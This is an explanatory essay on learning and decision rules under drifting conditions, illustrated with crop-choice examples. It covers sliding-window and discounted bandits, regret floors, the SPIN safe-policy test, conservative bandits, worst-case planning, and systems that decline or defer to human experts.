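Algorithms that never discard data can adapt very slowly. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) studies epsilon-greedy, a rule that usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. Suppose one variety always yields 0.5, while another yields 0 for 100 seasons and 1 after that. If the farmer picks at random in a tenth of the seasons, they plant the second variety about once every 20 seasons and have recorded about six zeros for it by the time it improves. They then need six good harvests to raise its average to 0.5, which takes about 120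 more seasons. The paper proves that, however often the rule picks at random, a single change can make it lose at least T/8.

### Sliding windows, discounting and restarts

Sliding-window UCB (for "upper confidence bound") uses only the last W rounds. As Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, describe it, the algorithm tries every option once and then, in each round,

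1. averages each option's rewards within the window;
2. adds a bonus for uncertainty, √(c ln(min(t, W))/N), where N is the number of times it chose that option within the window and c is a constant set by the user;
3. chooses the option with the highest total.

Suppose W is 20 and c is 0.5. In the last 20 seasons the farmer planted A 16 times, with an average yield of 0.60, and B four times, with an average of 0.50. The bonuses are 0.31 for A and 0.61 for B, so the totals are 0.91 and 1.11, and the algorithm plants B. Whenever B's results drop out of the window, its bonus grows again, so the algorithm never abandons B permanently.

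Discounting gradually reduces the weight of old results. A result k rounds old gets the weight g^k, where g is slightly less than 1. With g = 0.99, the weights add up to at most 100, so the method uses about as much data as a window of 100 rounds. A result from 100 rounds ago counts 37 percent as much as a new one, and one from 300 rounds ago counts 5 percent as much. Russac, Vernade and Cappé point out in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) that a discounting algorithm needs only running totals, while a window requires storing past choices.

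Restarting is the simplest method. The algorithm erases all its data at fixed intervals and starts learning again. It therefore has almost no data just after a restart, and by the end of the interval its oldest data are as old as the interval is long. Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, expect restarts to suit sudden changes and discounting to suit gradual ones, and they cite experiments that support this.

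*Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) found in simulations that sliding windows recovered quickly after sudden changes. Discounting did badly over long periods because the algorithm kept retrying poor options even when nothing was changing. A fixed window also limits how much evidence the algorithm can accumulate, so the difference in performance probably depends on the settings as well as the method.

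### The loss floor under steady drift

The best window follows from the same trade-off as in the earlier example of averaging temperatures. Suppose that rewards drift by v per round and that the noise in a single reward is of order one. An average of W rewards then has a sampling error of about 1/√W. It is also out of date by about vW, ignoring constant factors. The total error is roughly

1/√W + vW.

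The first term shrinks as W grows and the second increases. They are equal when W^(3/2) = 1/v, which gives

W ≈ v^(−2/3) and a loss per round of about v^(1/3).

For v = 0.001, the window is about 100 rounds and the loss about 0.1 per round, up to constant factors. Because the loss scales with the cube root of v, drift has to be eight times slower to halve the loss. More options increase the loss because they share the data in the window. With K options the loss is about (Kv)^(1/3), so ten options would raise it from 0.1 to about 0.22.

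Researchers usually state this result as a regret of about V^(1/3)T^(2/3) for a given number of options. If V is fixed, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Under steady drift, however, V is vT, and the bound becomes

(vT)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) = v^(1/3)T.

It now grows in proportion to T, as the table shows.

| Rounds | Regret, total change fixed at 1 | Loss per round | Regret, drift of 0.001 every round | Loss per round |
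|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 8,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 800 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.10 |

More experience therefore does not reduce the loss under endless drift. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) likewise state in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that the average loss can fade only if the changes shrink towards zero fast enough.

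No algorithm can beat this floor in the worst case. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) explains why with an example that divides time into equal periods. In each period, one option is slightly better than the rest, by about the smallest amount that an algorithm could detect before the period ends. Then another option becomes the best, so the algorithm has to start searching again just as it might have found the answer. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024) reports that Krishnamurthy and Gopalan proved in 2021 that the floor of v^(1/3) also applies when rewards can move by at most v per round.

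But a climate that keeps warming may be much easier than this worst case. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't keep falling by 0.001 per round for more than 1,000 rounds. If the gap between two varieties keeps moving in one direction, one variety overtakes the other at most once. The floor applies when options keep overtaking one another, which could happen if breeders kept releasing new varieties or the climate trend kept interacting with pests and prices.

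*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) presents a method with a regret bound of about √(KT(S+1)), where K is the number of options, T is the number of rounds and S is the number of times the best option changes. With two varieties, one change and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 200, or 0.02 per round, leaving out constants and logarithms. The method doesn't require S in advance.

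Drift that affects every option equally does not make an algorithm's choices worse, as Suk also shows. If warming lowers every variety's yield by the same amount, the farmer earns less but the best choice stays the same. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) therefore models each reward as the sum of a part shared by all options and a part specific to one. Only the specific parts can change which option is best. A farmer who measures yields relative to a neighbour's could remove much of the shared drift and use a longer window.

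Suk's worst-case regret also grows more slowly, like T^(3/5) instead of T^(2/3), if the gaps between options can change speed only gradually. As the changes become smoother, the rate approaches √T, the same as in a stable environment. These rates assume that the overall pattern of change stays fixed and is stretched over more rounds as T grows, so each round brings less change.

### When the drift rate is unknown

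The best window depends on v, which a farmer rarely knows. For v = 0.001, the formula above gives a total error of about 0.2 with a window of 100 rounds, 0.33 with 10 rounds, and 1.03 with 1,000 rounds, which is more than the whole range of possible rewards. When the drift rate is uncertain, it is therefore safer to make the window too short than too long by the same factor.

The discount factor, like a window, has to match an unknown rate of change, as *NCCL-BOT* (2026) notes. The paper uses bandit algorithms to tune communication between computer processors, and it tests discounting in a stable setting, after a sudden change and during a gradual one.

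*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) proposed using a second bandit algorithm to choose the window length. This "bandit-over-bandit" method divides time into blocks. At the start of each block, the upper algorithm picks a window length and starts a new copy of sliding-window UCB with it. The total reward in the block is the upper algorithm's feedback on that length. Because the best length may change over time, the upper algorithm is of a type designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily.

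In the longer version of their work, not knowing V adds at most about T^(3/4) to the total regret. After 10,000 rounds, that is at most about 0.1 per round, and the per-round amount shrinks as T grows. Under endless drift, the added regret from finding a good window therefore eventually becomes small compared with the floor, though not within a farmer's lifetime.

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) removed the extra term with a method called MASTER, which runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm with different lengths and random starting times. At any moment, only the copy with the shortest scheduled length acts and learns, while the others pause. Short copies are meant to detect large changes quickly, and longer ones to detect small changes.

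MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests finds a change. One checks whether a copy earned much more than the algorithm's earlier optimistic estimates, which suggests that some option has improved. The other checks whether rewards fall well short of those estimates. Wei and Luo prove that MASTER achieves the best possible growth rate in most of the settings they study without knowing how often or how much the world changes.

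That guarantee means little over realistic periods. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that neither of MASTER's tests can raise an alarm unless the planned number of rounds is at least 1.24 billion. At one decision an hour, that would take more than 140,000 years. For a bandit with two options, the minimum is 143 billion rounds. With fewer rounds, MASTER restarts at random. For up to 4 × 10^14 rounds, its regret bound is also higher than the largest possible regret. In simulations with sudden changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that algorithms with dedicated change detectors did better than MASTER.

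Suk shows that another algorithm, META, also adapts to unknown drift. It retries discarded options at random times, so it doesn't have to estimate how fast rewards are changing. Its bound contains the square of ln T, which is already about 48 at 1,000 rounds, so it may be just as uninformative for short periods. In principle, then, an algorithm doesn't need to know the drift rate, but these methods don't give a farmer with 30 harvests a usable way to choose a window.

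Mendelson and Tadmor showed in 2025 that a sliding window is not always the best choice, even with perfect knowledge of the drift. In environments with at most one sudden change, sliding-window UCB can lose at least about T^(2/3), whatever its window, while another algorithm loses only about √T, ignoring logarithms. A short window makes sliding-window UCB keep retesting options it has already compared, and a long one makes it slow to notice the change.

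The proof gives only a small minimum loss at ordinary horizons, about 61 over 10,000 rounds with two options, or 0.006 per round. The result is a reason to avoid windows over very long periods in a mostly stable world. It is a weaker objection under steady drift, where the worst-case loss of a well-chosen window already grows as slowly as possible.

### A correction for linear bandits

When options share features, an algorithm can learn about one option from the results of another. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as a crop variety's days to maturity and drought tolerance. The weights may drift, so the algorithm estimates them by regression on recent results. The farmer's harvest of one quick-maturing variety is therefore evidence about all the others.

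Cheung and colleagues originally claimed the T^(2/3) rate for sliding windows in this setting too, and later papers on discounting and restarts repeated the argument. Touati and Vincent found an error in the proof, which assumed that drift could make the estimated weights wrong by at most the total drift within the window. This is true of a plain average, because an average of past values can't lie outside their range. But regression combines results from options with different features, and Touati and Vincent gave counterexamples to the argument.

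In their corrected proof, the error from drift may be larger by a factor that grows like √W. For a fixed number of features, the total error per round becomes

1/√W + vW^(3/2).

The best window is now about v^(−1/2), and the guaranteed loss is about v^(1/4). For v = 0.001, the window falls from 100 rounds to 32 and the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.18. The regret bound for a fixed amount of change weakens from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4).

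Touati and Vincent credit Peng Zhao with finding the error first, and *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) also reports and fixes it. Cheung and colleagues acknowledged the error and limited their original claim to options whose features don't overlap. *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (2021) also recovers the faster rate in that case. The correction therefore doesn't affect a farmer who keeps a separate average for each variety.

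A better proof might still restore the faster rate, so the weaker bound doesn't prove that forgetting performs worse. MASTER achieves T^(2/3) for linear bandits, but it does so by restarting after it detects changes, which has the practical limits already described. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) improves the bound for discounting when there are many features but leaves the T^(3/4) rate unchanged. With ten features, its bound is about a quarter lower than Touati and Vincent's, again ignoring constants.

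### Rewards that only fall

Sometimes the direction of the drift is known. In a rotting bandit, for example, an option's average reward can fall but never rise. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) shows how an algorithm can use this knowledge to choose its window.

The RAW-UCB algorithm averages each option's latest result, its latest two, its latest three and so on, and adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average. If rewards only fall, the true average over any of these windows is at least as high as the expected next reward. Each total is therefore, with high probability, an upper limit on that expected reward, and the algorithm uses the lowest total for each option.

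| Latest results used | Average | Bonus | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 0.62 | 0.075 | 0.695 |

In this made-up example, the algorithm would use 20 results. Like ADWIN, the algorithm adjusts the window to the data, but it doesn't need to detect a change first. If rewards could rise, the method would fail, because an old average might be lower than the current value and so would no longer be an upper limit.

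Seznec and colleagues prove that knowing the direction of drift doesn't improve the worst case, where regret can still grow like T^(2/3). RAW-UCB comes close to this rate without being given V. When rewards fall in a few distinct steps and the best option is clearly ahead, its regret grows only like the logarithm of T. An option that was clearly worse can't have improved since, so the algorithm needs fewer retrials.

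The total drift, V, also stays bounded however long the problem lasts if rewards only fall and have a lowest possible value. A variety's yield, for example, can't fall below zero, so it can lose at most its starting yield. With V bounded, the average loss per round eventually shrinks toward zero.

A variety may lose disease resistance each time the farmer plants it, or lose yield to warming whether or not anyone plants it. RAW-UCB can handle either kind of decline without knowing which it faces. If one variety declines with use and another with time, however, every algorithm can lose at least about T/8. The farmer can't know in advance whether a variety will wear out with use. If it will, the farmer might do best to save it for later and first plant the one threatened by warming, while that one still yields well. Saving it is a mistake if it would never have worn out.

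Yields may also rise as the climate warms. A longer growing season may help a slow-maturing variety in a cool region, and better farming may raise the yields of every variety. An algorithm that assumes yields decline could then fail to retry varieties that had improved.

### Rare disasters and risky trials

Discarding old data can also discard the record of rare disasters. Suppose that crop variety A yields 0.80 in a normal season and nothing in a drought, while B always yields 0.75. If a drought occurs in one season in ten, A yields 0.72 on average, so B is better. But a record of nine seasons contains no drought 39 percent of the time, and A then looks better. With thirty seasons, A looks better only 18 percent of the time.

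The bonus for uncertainty gives no protection, because it makes a variety more attractive when the farmer has little experience of it. A partial remedy is to estimate how often droughts occur from recent seasons, and how much damage they do from the whole record. This would also have suited the French wheat forecasts. The remedy fails if the damage from droughts has changed, as happened when Malawi's farmers switched to faster-maturing maize.

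Retrying options can also take up many seasons. With five varieties and a window of nine seasons, sliding-window UCB has to plant each variety about once every ten seasons to keep any data on it. About four seasons in ten would go to varieties other than the favourite. A farmer can reduce that share by testing several varieties on small plots in the same season, but someone running a single reservoir cannot test options side by side.

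An organisation can also pay other people to experiment. Chakraborty and Chen analyse a setting in which people are compensated for choosing an option that currently looks worse, as a seed agency could do with farmers. For a fixed variation budget, the total payments grow more slowly than the number of rounds, at a rate that depends on the algorithm. But people may rate an option more highly if they were paid to try it, so the agency should measure harvests instead of asking farmers for their opinions.

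Regret is a poor measure when one failure can ruin the decision-maker, because it lets good seasons offset bad ones. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) studies algorithms that must also respect changing constraints, such as a limit on losses, and bounds the total violation without assuming the drift is known in advance. This bound still permits violations while the algorithm learns, and a single violation could ruin a farmer with no savings.

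## Decision rules that change course only on strong evidence

Algorithms that discard old data have to keep trying options that may do badly. Someone who can't risk a failed trial may prefer to keep the baseline policy until there is strong evidence for a better one. This prevents many rash changes, but under steady drift the baseline policy may be getting worse.

### Three rules for choosing a crop

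Suppose a farmer must buy seed before knowing whether the season's weather will follow the old climate or the new one. The table gives yields in tonnes per hectare. Regret is the yield lost compared with the best choice for the weather that occurs.

| Choice | Old climate | New climate | Average yield, 20% chance of new climate | Worst yield | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-season crop | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 4 |
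| Short-season crop | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 4 |
| Half of each | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 4 | 2 |

A farmer who maximises expected value plants the long-season crop. One who maximises the worst-case outcome plants the short-season crop, and one who minimises the maximum regret plants half of each.

Choosing by expected value gives the highest yield over many seasons if the probabilities are right. Small errors in the probabilities may not change the choice, because the long-season crop remains best until the chance of new-climate weather reaches 50 percent. But if that weather is becoming more common, an old record will understate its probability. If the true chance is already 60 percent, the long-season crop averages 5.2 tonnes and the short-season crop 6. The average also leaves out the risk of ruin, which matters to a farmer who needs four tonnes to repay a loan.

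Choosing the option with the best worst case requires no probabilities, so the rule avoids errors in probabilities estimated from an outdated record. But it makes the same choice whether the chance of new-climate weather is 50 percent or one in a thousand. At 20 percent, that choice gives up an average of 2.4 tonnes a season. The rule also relies on the yields in the table, which may be outdated too. In Malawi's 2015/16 drought, fast-maturing maize did worse than slow-maturing maize. If the short-season crop yielded only 1 tonne in the new climate, the rule would pick the long-season crop instead.

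The least-maximum-regret rule needs no probabilities either, and it limits the loss from a wrong guess to two tonnes. But its choice can depend on options that the farmer wouldn't plant. Suppose a seed company offers a crop that yields 12 tonnes in the new climate and nothing in the old one. The largest regret becomes 10 tonnes for the long-season crop, 8 for half of each, 6 for the short-season crop and 10 for the new crop. The rule now picks the short-season crop, although the yields of the original three choices haven't changed.

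### How SPIN decides whether to switch

A decision-maker with records of past results can also ask whether they justify a change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, proposed a method called SPIN for doing this under drift. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are a standard model of repeated decisions in which each action brings a reward and affects what happens next.) SPIN

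1. divides the past periods into one set for finding a candidate policy and another for testing it;
2. estimates how well the candidate and the baseline policy would each have done in every past period;
3. fits a trend to each series of estimates and extends it to the next period;
4. calculates confidence bounds for both forecasts;
5. switches only if the candidate's lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound.

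If the candidate fails, SPIN keeps the baseline, collects more data and tries again. Testing on separate data matters because a search through many policies tends to find one that did well only by chance on the data used for the search.

SPIN uses importance sampling to score a candidate policy that nobody has used. It multiplies each past reward by the probability that the candidate would have taken the same action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it. Suppose the old policy planted sorghum on a random quarter of fields and maize on the rest, while the candidate would plant sorghum on three quarters. Each sorghum harvest is then multiplied by three and each maize harvest by one third. Over many fields, the average of these weighted harvests matches what the candidate would have produced.

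The confidence bounds come from the wild bootstrap, a way to estimate uncertainty from a single series. It fits the trend, flips the sign of each period's error with probability one half, adds the errors back to the trend, then refits the trend and forecasts again. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how much the forecast could have varied by chance. Each error stays in its own period, so the method allows for some periods being noisier than others.

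The following made-up example uses a straight-line trend and five test periods.

| Period | Baseline policy | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Forecast for period 6 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

In period 5, the candidate's value is 7.4 and its trend line is at 7.2, so the error is +0.2. Flipping the sign of only that error changes the value to 7.0 and lowers the forecast from 7.5 to 7.18. Across all 32 possible sign patterns for the five errors, the candidate's lowest forecast is 7.16 and the baseline's highest is 5.98, so the candidate passes.

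Five periods are too few to trust this result. SPIN's actual safety test also scales each bootstrap forecast by its estimated standard error, which generally makes the bounds more accurate. An ordinary 95 percent range, which assumes bell-curve noise, is more than twice as wide here. It puts the candidate's lower bound at 6.78 and the baseline's upper bound at 6.72, so the candidate barely passes.

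### Why the baseline needs a forecast too

A method that assumed stationarity would compare the averages, 7.0 for the baseline and 6.6 for the candidate, and keep the baseline. Forecasting only the candidate would lead to the same choice, because with the wider range its lower bound of 6.78 is still below the baseline's historical average of 7.0. Either way, the farmer would keep a policy that will probably yield about 5.5, since the climate that produced its high average is disappearing.

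The opposite mistake is possible as well. If the two columns were swapped, the averages would favour switching to a policy in decline.

SPIN's test is stricter than necessary because it allows for the candidate doing unusually badly and the baseline unusually well at the same time. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a test that instead puts a lower bound on the difference between the two policies. It reports that, in simulations with more than 2,000 repetitions, this method chose a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 percent of the time. In the example, an ordinary 95 percent bound on the forecast difference puts the candidate's advantage at 0.95 or more, while the margin between the separate bounds is 0.06. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) likewise concludes that a rule about performance relative to a baseline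 should certify the comparison itself.

### What caution cost in the experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system where a user's interests changed seasonally. The baseline policy was nearly the best at the start, and SPIN was designed to choose a policy worse than the baseline no more than 5 percent of the time. One alternative method used a similar safety test but assumed that the environment did not change. A second method forecast the trend but had no safety test. The table shows how often each method used a policy worse than the baseline, followed by its average improvement over the baseline.

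| Speed of change | SPIN | Assumes stationarity | No safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.0%, 0.62 | 0.0%, 0.85 | 9.4%, 0.73 |
| 1 | 4.7%, 0.28 | 19.8%, 0.12 | 37.6%, 0.22 |
| 2 | 6.4%, 0.21 | 15.3%, 0.07 | 40.2%, 0.16 |
| 3 | 6.6%, 0.18 | 11.9%, 0.07 | 38.6%, 0.19 |

When nothing changed, SPIN gained 27 percent less than the method that assumed stationarity. Under drift, it gained more than twice as much as that method. Skipping the safety test brought almost no benefit at any drift speed. SPIN slightly exceeded its 5 percent limit at the two higher drift speeds. Using a quarter of the data for testing instead of half lowered the rate to between 3.6 and 5.4 percent, but reduced the gain under drift by about a fifth.

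The method that assumed stationarity failed most often when change was slowest. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change made its estimates noisier and less certain, so it kept the baseline more often. When change was slow, the estimates were certain enough for the method to switch to policies that were about to do worse. Treating a slowly warming climate as stationary could lead to the same error.

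The second experiment simulated insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes whose response to insulin and food varied over time. The baseline was a doctor's initial prescription, which set the dose before each meal from the patient's blood sugar and the meal's size. SPIN chose a treatment worse than this baseline at close to the 5 percent target rate, while the method that assumed stationarity did so much more often. Their average improvements were similar under drift, because the stationary method's occasional better choices made up for its harmful ones. A patient would therefore have good reason to prefer SPIN, which reduced the risk of harm with little loss in average improvement.

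Both simulations used cyclical change, so neither tested change that continues in one direction. SPIN also fitted its trends with sine and cosine waves, which suit cycles but eventually reverse direction. A user modeling steady warming would need a different form of trend, which would carry the risks of extrapolation.

### Where SPIN's guarantee stops

Chandak and colleagues prove that the bootstrap bounds reach the intended accuracy as the number of periods grows, if the trend has the right form and the noise is independent between periods. Weather noise is often not independent, since warm years tend to follow warm years.

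Performance must also change smoothly, and slow change in the environment doesn't guarantee this. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each step into the future counts 1 percent less than the one before. If the probabilities of what follows each action shift by a total of 0.001 between periods, a policy's performance can still change by as much as 9.9 per period, when the highest possible score is 100, because small changes can add up over a long chain of decisions. SPIN therefore assumes that performance itself follows a smooth trend, and a sudden jump, such as damage to a robot, breaks that assumption. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) proposes a newer way to estimate future performance under both smooth and abrupt change.

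These rules also require the drift to come from outside the system, not from its own decisions. A farmer who irrigates from a shrinking aquifer leaves less water for later seasons, so the result of a policy depends on which policies came before it. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* (Chandak, 2022) treats this as a separate problem and offers a first method for evaluating policies in this setting.

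Importance sampling also has high variance. If a candidate policy is twice as likely as the old policy to take each of ten actions in a row, the result of that sequence gets a weight of 1,024, and one lucky run can dominate the estimate. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action, because a farmer who has never planted sorghum, for example, has no sorghum harvests to reweight.

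### Planning for the worst plausible drift

When past results are too scarce to forecast from, a planner can instead assume a limit on how fast the world might change. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) assumes that the planner knows how the world works today but not how it will change. Its algorithm, RATS, plans several steps ahead, assuming the most harmful change the limit allows at each step, and picks the action with the best result under that assumption.

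This is less pessimistic than applying the best-worst-case rule to the payoff table. Suppose the chance of new-climate weather is 20 percent now and can rise by at most five percentage points a year. The long-season crop has the higher average yield until that chance reaches 50 percent, which takes at least six years, so a farmer choosing seed for next season can plant it. A farmer who must commit to a single crop for twenty years has reason to choose the short-season crop, because the long-season crop would average less than 5 tonnes a year if the chance rose at the maximum rate.

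Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS in a simulated grid with two bridges over holes. The goal on the right was closer, but either bridge could become slippery with time. RATS always set off to the left. A planner that assumed current conditions would last always went right, so it did well when the left bridge became slippery and badly when the right one did. RATS's results varied less. Its worst 5 percent of runs were also better on average than the worst 5 percent for a planner that knew exactly how conditions would change, because that planner maximised the average over all runs.

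If the limit is too low, the planner overlooks real dangers, and if it is too high, almost any action looks disastrous. An outdated record is also a poor guide to setting the limit, since a trend can speed up. Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe RATS as computationally intensive. With ten possible situations and four actions, each extra planning step multiplies the computation by about 40.

### Limiting losses while experimenting

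Whereas SPIN and RATS decide which policy to use next, conservative bandits limit how much a learner may lose while it experiments. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to try new website designs while keeping its total revenue to at least 90 percent of what the current design would have earned. The limit applies at every moment, so the company can't fall below it early on and make up the loss later.

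Let m be the average reward of the default option and a the share that the learner may lose. After t rounds, the budget for experiments is

(total expected reward so far) − (1 − a)mt.

Before each trial, the Conservative UCB algorithm cautiously estimates the budget that would remain afterwards. It runs the trial if that estimate is at least zero and otherwise uses the default. With a loss limit of 10 percent, each round of the default adds 10 percent of its reward to the budget, so nine rounds save just enough to try an option that might yield nothing. A farmer with one harvest a year would make the first trial in the tenth year, or in the fifth if the limit were 20 percent.

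Over long periods, this caution adds little regret. Wu and colleagues prove that it adds at most about K/(am) to the total, ignoring constants and logarithms, where K is the number of alternatives, a is the limit and m is the default reward. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With four alternatives, a default reward of 0.5 and a 10 percent limit, the added regret is about 80, compared with about 200 for ordinary learning over 10,000 rounds.

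The proofs assume that the default's average reward never changes. Suppose the default variety once yielded 0.5 and now yields 0.3, while another yields 0.4. The algorithm still uses 0.5 for the default, so it counts every trial of the other variety as a loss. After enough trials, it returns to the default permanently. A version that estimates the default's reward from experience would also adjust too slowly, because it averages all past results.

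Later work has kept much of this assumption. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) assumes the baseline's reward is known and constant. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) lets the baseline's reward vary between rounds, but assumes that the learner knows it and that the relationship between options and rewards is fixed.

*Prudent-Banker* (2026) objects that a rule permitting a 10 percent loss relative to the baseline can fall further and further behind the best policy over time. Its method aims to cap the total loss relative to the baseline and come close to the best single strategy in hindsight, even when outcomes arrive late. Under steady drift, both standards are too easy to meet, because the baseline may be getting worse and a single strategy never switches.

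### Safety limits that change with the environment

Some recent work allows the safety limits to change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a limit set before a system goes into use may stop being valid, and proposes basing limits on forecast conditions. A reservoir operator, for instance, could lower the maximum safe water level before a season with a high risk of floods. However, a bad forecast could then make both the safety limit and the decision worse.

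*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) distinguishes a limit on total harm from a ban on particular dangerous states. A farm with savings can tolerate some poor harvests if the total loss over several years stays within a limit, but a dam must never overflow, so limiting its average or cumulative harm isn't enough.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that safety violations can occur whenever the environment changes faster than the system can adjust. Waiting for strong evidence slows adjustment, so a confidence requirement that prevents bad switches can also cause safety violations.

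Existing methods struggle even when a change is known to have happened. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested learning methods on three simulated robots. Two had to move without breaking a speed limit while the simulation removed and restored their legs, and a robotic arm had to do various tasks without tipping over a mug. The methods generally could not stay within the safety limits while also retaining what they had learned under earlier conditions. Penalising changes to the most important parts of the network helped only partly. The changes were abrupt and their timing was known, so these tests do not cover slow drift. If conditions drift in one direction, forgetting old skills may do less harm, because the old conditions may not return.

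### Doing nothing is also a choice

Keeping the baseline can be riskier than changing course, and this objection applies to every rule that favours a baseline. Suppose an alternative crop yields the same as the current one today, but its advantage grows by 0.05 tonnes per hectare each year. A farmer who waits ten years to switch loses a total of 2.75 tonnes per hectare. If the yearly difference between the crops has noise of one tonne per hectare, the trend test described earlier needs 27 years to detect the trend, by which time the farmer has lost 18.9 tonnes per hectare.

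Forecasting the baseline answers only part of this objection. When the two sets of bounds overlap, SPIN keeps the baseline even if the candidate is probably better. Requiring a 95 percent probability that the candidate is better makes sense on average only if a bad switch does 19 times as much harm as failing to make a good one. That may be true for an insulin dose or an irreversible change to a dam, but it is unlikely for a seed variety the farmer can replace next year, so a lower standard of evidence is reasonable there.

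A small, reversible change can also provide the missing evidence. Planting half the land with each crop shows how they compare under the same weather every season, and changing only a tenth of the land would do the same with less risk.

A policy that beats the baseline can still be unsafe. If the baseline's yield falls to 1 tonne, a candidate that yields 2 tonnes can pass SPIN's test and ruin the farmer. The baseline therefore needs a minimum standard, such as the harvest required to repay a loan, and the farmer should check its forecast against that standard every year. If the baseline is likely to fall short and no alternative passes, keeping it is no longer the cautious choice, and the system has grounds to hand the decision over.

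## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

Handing over a decision helps only if the system detects that its own answer is unreliable and someone better able to decide is available. Most research is about detection. The resulting methods respond to new kinds of situations, but they can miss when the right answer to a familiar situation has changed.

### The option to decline

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a system that may decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states that under this rule, the system should decline when the expected loss from answering is at least as high as the loss from declining. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 0.2 for declining. The system should then answer a yes-or-no question only if it gives yes or no a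 probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above 0.8 doesn't affect the decision.

Under drift, the model's probabilities may be wrong. Suppose an outdated crop model gives a normal harvest a 90 percent chance when the true chance is 60 percent. The system calculates an expected loss of 0.1 from answering, so it answers. The true expected loss is 0.4, twice the loss from declining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. But setting those thresholds requires knowing where the model is overconfident, which old records may not show.

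Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) separate two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. A case is ambiguous if the model can't recover the right answer for that kind of input, for example because similar past cases had different outcomes. It is novel if it is very unlike the training data, and the survey lists drift as one source of novel cases. A summer hotter than any on record would count as novel. But if farmers have switched to another maize variety, a model that uses only weather data could be confidently wrong about an ordinary dry spell, because the weather itself resembles the training data.

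### Estimating whether the human will do better

In learning to defer, the system estimates how likely it and a human expert each are to be right about a case, and hands the case over if the expert is at least as likely to be right. A system that is 80 percent sure would defer to an expert who gets 85 percent of such cases right, but not to one who gets 75 percent right.

An expert's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, meaning the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the expert's recent record and tested it on image labelling, using simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real people over a session.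 When the simulated expert was based on the person whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system and expert together were 93.7 percent accurate, compared with 90.4 percent for a system that ignored time. Using that person's 200 real answers instead of simulated ones gave a similar gain of 3.8 percentage points.

Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. An expert whose knowledge slowly goes out of date follows no such repeating pattern, so feedback would matter more. But the system receives the expert's answers only when it defers. As Mou and colleagues note, a system that rarely defers can't detect that an expert has improved, so it should sometimes defer to check. Their method also assumes that the task itself stays the same, which isn't true in a warming climate.

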